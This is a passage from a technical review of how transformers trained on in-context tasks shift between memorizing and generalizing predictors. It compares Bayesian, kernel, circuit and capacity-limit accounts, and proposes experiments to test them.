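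The kernel result shows that a network can generalize first and memorize later without building two competing circuits, since a single learner that adds terms in a fixed order does the same. The circuits found in transformers may still be how a transformer computes these terms, and learned features let it reach M with far less data than a kernel requires. The kernel theory also has no counterpart to some findings about circuits. It gives average learning curves that do not depend on starting weights, so it cannot explain why some networks formed an induction head and others never did when trained on identical data. In the image task of Singh and colleagues, transplanting one layer changed which strategies a network could learn, which is evidence about the particular parts that those networks share.

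### Attention models with exact solutions

Linear attention, a simple form of attention, computes the same degree-3 expression. It omits the softmax, which standard attention uses to turn similarities into weights by exponentiating and rescaling them. Without the softmax, a single layer can multiply the sum of the $y_i x_i$ by a learned matrix and apply the result to the query. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, published in 2025 by Yue Lu, Mary Letey and colleagues, is the forerunner of the current theories. According to Cagnetta and Christensen, it gives exact learning curves for regression and a sharp transition as the number of tasks increases. But linear attention cannot reproduce M, so the model can never move from G to M.

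Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training of such a layer exactly over time for any finite set of prompts. Because the output is linear in the weights, the training equations split into independent directions. Starting from zero, the weight $z_i$ along direction i follows

$$z_i(t) = z_i(\infty)\left(1 - e^{-h_i t}\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The steepest directions settle first. This is the same principle as in kernel regression, with training time in place of the number of samples.

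Bai and Huang compared training sets of 10 and 100 prompts, with 10 dimensions, 100 examples per prompt and a different task for each prompt. With 10 prompts, the training error fell almost to zero and the error on new tasks rose. With 100, both errors fell steadily. Bai and Huang call the first outcome memorization, but the layer fitted 10 individual answers with 110 adjustable weights. Unlike M, it did not learn to recognize tasks in new prompts. Their model explains how the outcome changes with the number of prompts, but no network in these runs generalized first and memorized afterward.

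Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, find that linear attention learns in two stages. They draw half of their regression vectors from one group of directions and half from a second, overlapping group. A shared direction occurs in both halves of the data, so it has twice the variance of a direction that occurs in only one, and the layer initially learns it twice as fast.

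This modest advantage becomes large because growth feeds on itself. If $q_s$ and $q_u$ are the layer's weights for shared and unshared directions, both starting at a small value $q_0$, then early in training

$$q_u \approx \sqrt{q_0\, q_s}$$

In a simulation with six shared directions, four unshared ones and a starting value of 0.005, this relation implies that the layer has learned less than 1 percent of the unshared directions when it finishes the shared ones. It then learns the unshared directions quickly, because learning the shared ones has already strengthened a weight that both sets depend on. Kwon and colleagues calculate that the overlap can shorten the slow early phase by up to 17 percent, compared with spreading the same directions over a single group. This calculation extends the early relation to the point where the layer has finished learning the shared directions. Kwon and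 colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on overlapping groups and saw the initial plateau end sooner.

This is a second way that common structure can be learned before particular structure, but both stages belong to a generalizing rule. The vectors come from continuous distributions, so there is no list of D tasks to memorize. One layer of linear attention also cannot compute M, which weights each stored task by an exponential of how well it fits the prompt. An exact solution for an attention network's transition from G to M would need to keep the softmax or another nonlinear step.

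## Whether generalization lasts when there are many training tasks

With a moderate number of training tasks, networks often generalize first and memorize later. With many tasks, they are still generalizing when training stops. Researchers disagree about whether these networks have settled on generalizing permanently or are partway through a switch to memorizing that takes longer than any training run so far.

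### The case for lasting generalization

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues argued that above the task-diversity threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to G. They expected the change from M to G to become a sharp jump at a fixed number of tasks as the training data grew without limit. On the Bayesian account, the threshold instead keeps rising as training continues.

For their main regression network, doubling the batch size and doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold. To check whether the networks above the threshold were merely undertrained, they extended the smaller network's training from 500,000 steps to 2 million. Its threshold did not move. Above the threshold, the distance to G fell throughout training, and the learning curves looked like those of a network trained on unlimited tasks.

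The step at which the smaller network came closest to G grew roughly with the square root of D. If that trend had continued, networks trained on somewhat more than 1,000 tasks should also have turned away from G during the longer runs, but they never did. Raventós and colleagues concluded that learning itself differs on the two sides of the threshold.

They found a similar division in the weights. The training loss did not rise much along a straight line between the weights of a network trained on very many tasks and those of one trained on unlimited tasks. It rose a lot when the first network had trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. The networks trained on very many tasks had therefore ended up in the same low-loss region as the one trained on unlimited tasks. But this only describes where they were when training stopped. It does not rule out a later switch to M, because networks that make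 that switch also spend time near G first.

Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were finite and that their learning rate decayed. The rate rose during the first half of each run and fell during the second, so the networks were changing less and less when any late switch would have occurred.

### Moving toward both predictors at once

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that their own regression networks refute this claim. They trained the networks on 8-dimensional tasks with a context length of 32 for 100,000 steps. With 256 or 512 tasks, the distance to G kept shrinking, as Raventós's team had observed, but the distance to M shrank faster, so the relative distance rose. With 64 tasks, the distance to G shrank and then grew again. They think the distance to G would probably start to grow eventually at every task diversity they examined, although this might take very long training.

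It may seem odd that a network can approach both predictors while moving from one toward the other. To see how, let p be the fraction of the way the network's outputs have moved from G to M, and let ε be the average squared error in directions unrelated to the difference between them. Using squared error as the distance,

$$d(h,G) = p^2\, d(G,M) + \varepsilon, \qquad d(h,M) = (1-p)^2\, d(G,M) + \varepsilon$$

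Suppose G and M are a distance of 1 apart. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while ε falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the distance to G falls from 0.11 to 0.06 and the distance to M falls from 0.91 to 0.66. The drop in errors unrelated to the choice between G and M hides the network's movement away from G.

Substituting these distances into the formula for relative distance gives exactly p, because ε cancels. The rise that Wurgaft and colleagues measured is therefore a real movement toward M. A shrinking distance to G does not by itself show that a network is settling on G.

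However, the rise does not show that M will eventually replace G. A relative distance that has gone from 0.1 to 0.2 might continue to 1 or stop at 0.3. A network can also move a little toward M without storing any individual task. For instance, the average of a finite set of training vectors is never exactly zero, so a network that starts from this average predicts the training tasks slightly better than G does. In Turnbull and Simon's kernel theory, this average is the first part of M that the learner acquires, but the resulting move toward M is small and soon stops growing.

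The task counts of 256 and 512 are also well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues reported. Thresholds differ between networks, so this does not invalidate the comparison. But a direct refutation would require training Raventós and colleagues' own networks for longer, until their behavior moved away from G.

### Testing the crossover time

The Bayesian formula predicts a finite crossover time whenever M has a lower loss than G, which is true in principle for any finite number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the predicted times on urns with 8 colors and 128 draws per sequence. They trained networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256, and 10 million steps with 512. The time at which the relative distance reached 0.5 grew faster than linearly with D, as they had predicted.

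The crossovers fit the predicted curve well at first, but the last two came later than predicted because the networks moved toward M more slowly than expected. These two points matter most for the dispute because they come from the highest task diversities. The delay could mean that the crossover time grows even faster than the formula predicts, or it could be a side effect of how the team trained the networks.

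This test used learning-rate annealing, which gradually reduces the size of the optimizer's steps. The learning rate fell in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, so the sum of the learning rates over a run grows only with the square root of its length. Training 100 times longer then allows about 10 times as much total movement. If the total movement required were proportional to D, the crossover time in steps would grow as D². The formula produces the same slowdown when α is 0.5. Some of the faster-than-linear growth may therefore come from the schedule, and the test cannot separate this effect from that of the tradeoff between loss and complexity.

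Wurgaft and colleagues chose annealing because networks trained at a constant rate often stopped short of M. With 256 urns, for example, the relative distance rose along an S-shaped curve and then leveled off well before 1. Under the formula, p(M) should instead approach 1 as evidence accumulates. A network that levels off below 0.5 would never reach the crossover.

They explain the plateaus by a loose analogy with Gibbs sampling, which explores a probability distribution through random changes. Geman and Geman showed that lowering the temperature of such a sampler slowly enough makes it much more likely to end in the most probable state. Similarly, a network with a constant learning rate may keep moving without settling on M, while a decaying rate may let it settle.

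Annealing brought some networks closer to the predicted curve in both the urn and regression tasks, but not reliably. Longer training could produce a plateau even under conditions where annealing had worked in a shorter run. In regression, annealing worked with a warm-up of 500 steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its maximum, but failed with a warm-up of 5,000. In the usual form of this schedule, the length of the warm-up also determines when the decay starts, so the longer warm-up would leave the learning rate about three times as high for the rest of training.

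When memorization takes over, and perhaps whether it does, thus depends on a schedule that the formula leaves out. This weakens the prediction of eventual memorization. It also weakens the opposite claim, because Raventós's networks were trained with a decaying schedule too and might behave differently under another one.

### A possible limit on storage

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy propose that generalization lasts only when the number of training chains exceeds a capacity threshold. This threshold is far higher than the kinetic threshold of about 94 chains, above which the induction head forms before memorization. Between the two thresholds, they expect the network to generalize for a while and then memorize. Above the capacity threshold, they expect it never to memorize, because it cannot store and retrieve the chains well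 enough to improve on $G_2$, the predictor that counts pairs of symbols.

To estimate this threshold, they measured how long each network stayed in the generalizing phase. They timed the interval from the appearance of $G_2$ until the training loss fell below that of $G_2$, which is impossible without some memorization. At each D, they took the median over four networks with different starting weights. The intervals fitted a power law:

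$$\text{interval} \propto (D_c - D)^{-2}$$

$D_c$ is the capacity threshold, estimated at about 7,000 chains. The interval grows without bound as $D$ approaches $D_c$. A second analysis estimated the fraction of chains each network would memorize if training continued to convergence. This fraction declined above about 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reached zero near 5,000.

Both estimates depend on extrapolation, and the evidence for an infinite interval is weaker than the formula suggests. Between 1,000 and 4,000 chains, the power law multiplies the interval by 4, exactly as linear growth would. The difference becomes large only closer to the threshold. Between 4,000 and 6,000 chains, the power law gives a factor of 9 and linear growth a factor of 1.5. (The actual fit also includes a linear offset, which makes the two even harder to tell apart at low D.)

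In the second estimate, the memorized fraction falls in a straight line to zero, which means that beyond some point, adding chains makes the network store fewer in total. This is puzzling because a network with room for 2,000 chains could still store 2,000 of 10,000, or 20 percent. Interference between stored chains could cause this decline, but the fraction might also flatten out and never reach zero.

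Gibson, Cui and Reddy call the capacity threshold a hypothesis. They point out that the loss keeps falling slowly during long runs, so a network that appears to have settled on $G_2$ might still memorize if trained for long enough.

To find out what could limit storage, they built a minimal model of the memorizing circuit. It keeps the encoder, the averaged task vector and the decoder, but has no attention layers. For each version of the model, they searched for the D at which its training loss was no longer lower than that of $G_2$.

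Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed this limit, but removing a hidden layer from the decoder lowered it tenfold. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 numbers. Turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities therefore seems to be harder than identifying the chain.

The minimal model supports a capacity limit, but it cannot form an induction head, so it does not show what a full transformer would do after learning $G_2$. The minimal model also implies that any such threshold depends on the network, so with the same number of chains, a network with a deeper decoder might eventually memorize while a shallower one generalized forever.

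The regression experiments give mixed evidence on this point. Increasing the width or depth of the smaller network raised its threshold, as a capacity limit would predict. But widening the main network had no effect on its threshold, so Raventós and colleagues suggest that it was already large enough that capacity did not matter. If they are right, capacity cannot explain why their main network kept generalizing.

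The Bayesian formula could accommodate a capacity limit. It calculates ΔL from an exact version of M, which a small network may be unable to build. One could instead use the loss of the best memorizing predictor that the network can represent. This loss would rise with D and eventually equal G's, at which point the crossover time would become infinite. If the remaining advantage shrank in a straight line to zero at $D_c$, the crossover time near that point would be proportional to

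$$(D_c - D)^{-1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With α at 0.5, the exponent is −2, the same as measured for Markov chains. The match is only suggestive, because the measured interval ends when memorization first becomes visible in the loss, while the crossover comes when M and G have equal weight. Also, no one has fitted α for these networks.

### Training steps and training data

Cagnetta and Christensen expect any network with enough parameters and training to lose generalization as the dataset grows, but their linear law gives the amount of data needed to reach M, not the number of training steps. They used wider networks for larger numbers of urns and kept training until further passes over the data no longer helped noticeably. The law therefore describes what a network can learn from the data when it has enough capacity and training, and it doesn't rule out a capacity threshold in a network of fixed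 size.

| Account | What it measures | Growth with D | When generalization lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational account | Training steps until M and G have equal weight | Faster than linear | Only as ΔL approaches zero |
| Capacity threshold | Training steps from the appearance of G until the loss falls below G's | Infinite at a finite D | At any D above the threshold |
| Learning-curve theory | Number of sequences in the training set | Linear | Only if the network or its training is limited |

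Linear and faster-than-linear growth do not contradict each other here, because the first is measured in distinct training sequences and the second in training steps. In the long urn runs, every step supplied 64 fresh sequences, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen reused a fixed set of sequences many times. For 512 urns with 8 colors and 128 draws, the linear law puts the scale for learning M at 32 sequences, or half of one training step. No learner could know every urn that early, but about 3,500 sequences are enough on average to draw each urn at least once, and a network sees that many in 55 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues planned 10 million steps for this case. A shortage of data cannot explain such a long delay, so the cause must lie in how the network learns or in what it can represent.

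By contrast, if a fixed dataset contains too few sequences to determine the urns, a network can train on it for any number of epochs without reaching M. Generalization would then last for a reason unrelated to complexity or capacity.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could test the capacity hypothesis by taking the transformer used for Markov chains and training it on 10,000 chains to reproduce the output probabilities of the best memorizing predictor, $M_2$. They could then return it to ordinary training. If its loss fell below that of $G_2$ and stayed there, the network would have enough capacity for useful memorization, and ordinary training alone would have failed to find it in the time available. If the network learned to memorize but then drifted back to $G_2$, this would contradict the Bayesian formula, which allows no return from M to G.

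If the network still failed to learn $M_2$ with this direct help, that would be evidence for a capacity limit, especially if a wider network or one with a deeper decoder succeeded on the same chains. Nguyen and Reddy used similar reasoning when they tested an MLP by itself.

Testing how the crossover time grows would require a separate set of long runs with one architecture and one learning-rate schedule, with D increasing from a few hundred toward the proposed limit of 7,000 chains. Researchers could record both the first sign of memorization and the crossover, then fit each formula to the runs with fewer chains and use it to predict the rest. The interval should grow about ninefold between 4,000 and 6,000 chains if the capacity estimate is right, and in a wider network this steep rise should occur at a higher number of chains.

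## Whether the complexity penalty and the averaging describe the network or only the fit

Longer runs could show whether Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives the right crossover times, but not whether a transformer works the way the formula assumes. The formula assumes that long programs are harder for a transformer to learn than short ones, and that the transformer averages the predictions of M and G. With three fitted numbers, the formula might match the border between M and G even if both assumptions were false. The team takes the formula's accuracy as evidence that the network works roughly this way. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily the formula could have failed.

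### What each measure of complexity gives in advance

A complexity measure can predict which strategy a network will choose only if someone can calculate it before training the network. The competing accounts rely on five quantities, which differ a lot in how well they meet this condition.

| Measure | What the calculation requires | What remains unknown before training |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed code | Programs for M and G, and the list of tasks | How much each bit costs (β) |
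| Local learning coefficient | Trained networks that stand in for M and G | The coefficient itself |
| Number of unknown parameters | D, m and C | How many training steps the learning takes |
| Kernel eigenvalues | A kernel and the set of training tasks | Whether a transformer learns in the same order |
| Storage capacity | Networks trained at many values of D | The capacity itself |

Compressed code is the most general of these because it applies to any task for which one can write M and G as programs. But it ignores the architecture, so it is a doubtful guide to what is hard for a transformer. Ridge regression, for example, inverts a matrix. In PyTorch this takes one function call, and the team did not include the library's code in the compression. A transformer has no such function and has to approximate the result with its attention and MLP layers. The team acknowledges that some library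 functions may be easier for a transformer to implement than others.

The measures also differ in how fast the penalty on M rises with D. When D goes from 32 to 128, the number of unknown parameters quadruples. The penalty based on code length roughly doubles if β is 0.5, while the local learning coefficients that Carroll's group estimated hardly changed. A storage limit adds no penalty until the network reaches its capacity.

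Fitting β hides much of this disagreement. Once the table of tasks makes up nearly all of M's program, M's size is proportional to D and the penalty is proportional to $D^{\beta}$, so any other measure proportional to D would fit about equally well. For example, counting the numbers in the table instead of the 32 bits that each one takes up divides the penalty by about 5.7 when β is 0.5. Dividing γ by 5.7 as well leaves every crossover time unchanged and only makes the switch to M more gradual. The high correlations between p(M) and relative distance mostly reflect the position of the border, so they do not distinguish program length from a count of parameters.

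The sharpness of the switch would be a better test. The team fitted a logistic curve to each urn network, with steepness b and midpoint $N_0$. Multiplying the values that the Bayesian formula requires for these two numbers gives

$$b\,N_0 = \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The loss difference and γ cancel out, so each network's curve gives a separate estimate of its complexity penalty. If β is 0.5 and the table dominates, the product should double whenever D quadruples. The team did not report this comparison. If the product stayed flat or fell as D rose, the complexity term would locate the border correctly but would not describe how networks cross it.

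### Removing parts of the formula

The team removed the three fitted parameters one at a time to test whether the formula needs them all. The fit became worse each time.

Without β, the penalty on M is far too large and the border far too sharp. For the table of 256 urns in the earlier example, the penalty would be about 45,000 nats. If the crossover came at 2 million steps and α were 0.5, M's weight would rise from 0.12 to 0.88 within about 350 steps, whereas real networks change much more gradually.

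Without α, the formula counts every training step as supplying as much evidence as the first, so it predicts memorization too early. This matters most on a map with a wide range of D. Suppose the complexity term divided by the loss difference is 100 times as large at the highest D as at the lowest. The crossover times differ by a factor of 10,000 with α at 0.5, but by a factor of only 100 without α. If the formula without α gets the time right for networks with few tasks, it will predict that networks with many tasks memorize during runs in which they actually kept generalizing.

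These tests show that evidence has to accumulate slowly and that the penalty has to grow more slowly than M's table. They do not show that the penalty has anything to do with program length, because the team did not try replacing the compressed size with another quantity, such as the number of tasks. Program length makes a distinctive prediction only when D is small enough for the code itself to matter, and it had problems in that range.

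### Multiplying the generalizing program by five

In the classification maps with 16-dimensional items, the formula mispredicted the networks' behavior when there were few items. M and G had nearly the same loss there, so training supplied little evidence for one over the other. Their compressed programs were also about the same size, so the complexity penalty was close to zero. The formula therefore gave M and G similar weights, but the networks behaved almost exactly like M.

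Wurgaft and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the size of G's program by 5 in these three maps. The fit improved, but the formula still gave M too little weight at some low values of D.

Suppose, using invented sizes, that the code for G and the code for M without its table each take 8,000 bits, and that each stored item adds 16 numbers of 32 bits, or 512 bits. Before the correction, M is more complex than G from the first item on. After the correction, G counts as 40,000 bits, so M is simpler up to about 62 items, and the simplicity bias favors memorizing in that range.

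In the team's interpretation, a transformer can memorize a few items much more easily than it can learn to copy. This is plausible, since Nguyen and Reddy's networks and those trained on a few Markov chains also memorized first. But the team inferred that M is simpler from the same behavior that its simplicity was supposed to predict. Changing β could not have reversed the order, so the factor of 5 is effectively a fourth parameter, chosen by hand.

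The remaining maps needed no such correction. When there are many tasks, M is harder to learn than G by every measure that grows with D, so the prediction that generalization comes first does not depend on the details of the compression. When there are few tasks, the order depends on what the network can build easily, which compressed code does not measure.

### Intermediate outputs without averaging

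The formula also implies that a network between M and G outputs a weighted average of their predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open how a transformer would compute such an average. Processes other than averaging can also produce a relative distance of 0.5.

A network might store half of its urns and treat the rest as new. Its outputs would then match M on prompts from the stored urns and G on the others, and only the average over many prompts would lie halfway between M and G. A plot of the relative distance for each urn would then show clusters near 0 and 1.

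A network might also add the log odds from memory and copying, as Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model does, instead of averaging predictions. Suppose each strategy alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. Any weighted average of the two is also 0.95, but adding their log odds gives 0.997. A classification network that was more confident than both M and G would therefore not be averaging them. The team's agreement score for classification could easily fail to show this, because it normally doesn't depend on how confident the predictions are.

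The weights may also change within a prompt. The formula gives each network a single weight for all positions, but urn networks in a later study behaved more like M near the start of a sequence. This is unsurprising because a network can learn M's first prediction, the average of the training urns, without storing any urn.

### Reading a network's beliefs from its own predictions

In that study, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, three researchers at Monash University look for the beliefs behind a network's predictions. They point out that different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Suppose one learner is certain that an urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another thinks it is equally likely to hold only red or only blue balls. Both give the next ball a 0.5 chance of being red.

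We can tell the learners apart by letting them continue the sequence. The first will generate a mixture of colors, while the second will draw one ball at random and then repeat its color forever. The Monash researchers do the same with transformers, using a method called predictive Monte Carlo. They sample a ball from the network's prediction, add it to the prompt, and repeat. The color frequencies of the finished sequence count as one sample of the urn implied by the network's predictions. Generating many such sequences gives a distribution over urns, which is the network's implied prior if the original prompt was empty and its implied posterior otherwise.

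The method relies on de Finetti's theorem, which applies when every ordering of the same balls is equally probable. Such a sequence behaves as if someone had picked an urn at random and then drawn balls from it, and the long-run frequencies identify the urn. In the earlier two-urn example, continuations generated by M end up near 90 or 20 percent red, while those generated by G are equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Before the first ball, though, M and G give red similar probabilities, 0.55 and 0.50.

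The researchers trained new networks on urns, regression and Markov chains. D ranged from 1 to 4,096 for urns and from 1 to 65,536 for regression. For regression, they changed the output from a single number to probabilities over 256 intervals so that they could sample from it. From each completed sequence, they fitted a regression vector for regression and estimated the transition table for Markov chains.

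At low D, the implied priors matched the set of training tasks. With 8 tasks in the urn and regression settings, the implied posteriors also matched M's posteriors after prompts from training tasks. As D rose, the implied posteriors moved away from M's toward G's. With 32 tasks, the posteriors in both settings first approached G's during training and later moved toward M's. The same happened with 8 Markov chains. The threshold and transience therefore appear in the networks' implied beliefs as well as their predictions.

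For urns, the new method showed the threshold although a comparison of predictions did not. The researchers used prompts of only 16 balls, and they attribute the difference to the networks' M-like behavior at early positions.

In regression with 8 tasks, however, the posterior recovered after a prompt from a new task matched neither M's nor G's. The researchers give two possible reasons. The network's actual posterior may differ from both, or its predictions may violate the conditions the method requires. They did not check these conditions because no practical test exists for trained transformers. They argue that a match between the recovered distribution and a known one is good evidence that the method worked. They also trained each network with only one random seed.

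### A mixture with fixed weights

These results show that networks move between M and G, but not whether a network in transition is a mixture of the two. The researchers measured the distance to each posterior separately and never compared the networks with a mixture.

A consistent Bayesian mixing M and G would update their weights with every ball. Some of its continuations would then settle on a training urn, and the rest would spread out as they do under G.

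Wurgaft and colleagues' formula keeps the weights fixed instead, and the continuations would look different. Suppose the prompt is already long enough for M to have settled on one urn. G predicts roughly the frequencies seen so far, so the average of the two lies partway toward that urn. Every new ball pulls the frequencies a little closer to it. If p is the weight on M, then as the sequence grows from $n_0$ to n balls, the average distance from the urn shrinks by a factor of about

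$$\left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{p}$$

With a weight of 0.5, going from 16 to 255 balls reduces the distance to a quarter of its original value. All the continuations would move gradually toward training urns, rather than some ending up there and others remaining far away.

Fixed weights also make the order of the balls matter. With the two training urns from the earlier example and equal weights on M and G, the probability of drawing red then blue is 0.147, and the probability of drawing blue then red is 0.145. A consistent Bayesian would give both sequences the same probability. The difference is small, but it violates the assumption behind predictive Monte Carlo. If the formula were exactly true of a network halfway between M and G, the distribution that predictive Monte Carlo recovers would not be a posterior.

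The Monash group's measurements could distinguish these cases. They use the squared energy distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. If a network's posterior P is a true mixture with weight p on M's posterior, then

$$\mathcal{E}^2(P,M) = (1-p)^2\,\mathcal{E}^2(M,G), \qquad \mathcal{E}^2(P,G) = p^2\,\mathcal{E}^2(M,G)$$

Suppose the squared distance between M's and G's posteriors is 1 and p is 0.3. The network should then be at a squared distance of 0.49 from M's posterior and 0.09 from G's. The square roots, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to the distance between M's and G's posteriors. For any posterior that is not a mixture, their sum is larger. This check would have to be run separately for each prompt, since a consistent Bayesian's weights differ between prompts. The M and G distributions would also have to come from continuations of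 the same length, because a finite sequence blurs the frequencies. The networks with 32 tasks would be a good place to start, at the checkpoints between their approach to G and their later move to M.

### One network halfway, or half the networks

A posterior weight of 0.5 could mean that each network averages M and G equally, or that half the networks follow M and half follow G. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies the first. Each of their maps has only one network per value of D, so the maps do not show how much networks trained on the same tasks differ.

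In the free-energy account, the posterior is a distribution over weight settings. A trained network has only one setting, which may lie in the region of M or of G. A Bayesian prediction would average over many settings, but a single setting need not produce that average by itself.

Nguyen and Reddy's runs and the Markov chain runs in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* both had all-or-nothing outcomes near the threshold, which seem to fit this second reading better.

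Averaging could explain why some networks leave G earlier than others, but not why many of the memorizing networks in both experiments had never generalized. The crossover is so sharp that small differences between runs could look like a split. With a complexity term of 100 and α at 0.5, a network's weight on M at the average crossover time would be about 0.01 if its own crossover came 10 percent later than average, and about 0.99 if it came 10 percent earlier.

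One could also give each starting point its own prior odds, but the prior would then describe the initial weights instead of the simplicity of the strategies.

Averaging has better support when a network moves gradually from G to M. In the urn task, individual networks passed smoothly through the intermediate values, so a single network can be partway between the two strategies for a long time. The evidence suggests that the formula's weights describe this later drift better than they describe whether a network learns to generalize at all.

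### The charge of fitting too much

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Bayesian models of human thought. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected that many such models are poorly constrained by what is known about mental processes and the environment. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that researchers can adjust the priors and other assumptions after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a non-Bayesian model would do as well. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012) that researchers should test particular models rather than the Bayesian framework as a whole. They also held that explaining why a behavior suits a problem is compatible with explaining its mechanism.

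Both sides have a point about transformers. Three fitted parameters are few for 11 training runs, but the team also chose which strategies to compare, what to leave out of the compression and when to start applying the formula. The factor of 5 is the kind of later adjustment Bowers and Davis had in mind.

On the other hand, much of the formula is fixed before any fitting, and it cannot fit every result. No choice of α, β and γ could compensate for the problem with 16-dimensional items, so the model needed a correction.

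The missing part is the comparison with a non-Bayesian model. An ordinary logistic regression on training time and task diversity would also have three parameters:

$$p(M) = \sigma(c_0 + c_1 \log N - c_2 \log D)$$

This formula contains no losses, programs or priors. If it predicted the held-out points equally well, the Bayesian formula's accuracy would be only weak evidence for its explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the Bayesian formula only with reduced versions of itself. A fair test would fit both formulas to networks trained on few tasks and use them to predict networks trained on many. The Bayesian formula should have an advantage in that test, because it can calculate how the loss difference shrinks as D grows.

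### Can circuits produce the posterior?

Wurgaft and colleagues see the tradeoff between loss and complexity as explaining why the circuits compete, and the circuit theories as explaining how. They compare the log odds to the free energy that physicists use to describe phase transitions without following every particle. The circuit theories also simplify the network. Nguyen and Reddy call their reduced model phenomenological because they did not derive it from the full transformer.

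A simple model shows how the two accounts could fit together. Let p be the memorizing circuit's share of the output. Suppose the share grows in proportion to the loss difference, but slowly when either circuit has almost no share, because gradient descent then has little effect on it. Suppose also that learning slows down as a power of the number of steps:

$$\frac{dp}{dN} = \gamma(1-\alpha)N^{-\alpha}\,\Delta L\;p(1-p)$$

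The solution is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L + \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the memorizing circuit's share at the start. This has the same form as the Bayesian formula, but the last term takes the place of the complexity penalty. If the memorizing circuit starts with a share of one in a thousand, the penalty is 6.9. On this view, M is "complex" because its circuit starts out weak, whether or not its program is long.

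This model would explain why the Bayesian curve can fit a gradual change from G to M even if the network never weighs hypotheses. It would also explain why the size of compressed code is only sometimes a good measure of complexity. A circuit that stores many tasks may well take longer to build, but so may a copying circuit whose parts are useless until they work together.

Even so, a single penalty may not be enough. Gibson, Cui and Reddy argue that their two thresholds explain why the choice between memorizing and generalizing sometimes seems to depend on how fast the circuits form and sometimes on how much the network can store. The penalty in the Bayesian formula would have to reflect speed near the lower threshold and capacity near the higher one. They see a possible parallel in diffusion models. Recent work suggests that these models generalize early in training, memorize later when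 the dataset is larger, and don't memorize at all beyond a dataset size that depends on the model.

One could test whether the accounts are compatible by training each circuit on data that only its strategy can solve. The time each circuit takes to form would give its penalty, which should then predict the border when both circuits learn from ordinary data. This approach is promising where circuits are nearly independent, as in Nguyen and Reddy's task. It seems to fail in the image task of Singh and colleagues, where copying stalled when trained alone but formed quickly on ordinary data. The penalty measured from copying alone would be enormous, and it would wrongly predict that copying could not form on ordinary data. When strategies share parts, how hard one is to learn depends on whether the network is also learning the other, and a prior that gives each strategy a fixed complexity cannot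 represent this.

Researchers could also test whether the log odds alone summarize the competition. They could train two networks on the same 256 urns with different learning-rate schedules, stop each when its relative distance reaches 0.5, and then continue training both under identical conditions. If the log odds are a sufficient summary, the networks should move toward M at the same rate. If one reached M while the other stayed halfway, their earlier training would have left a difference in the circuits that the posterior does not capture.
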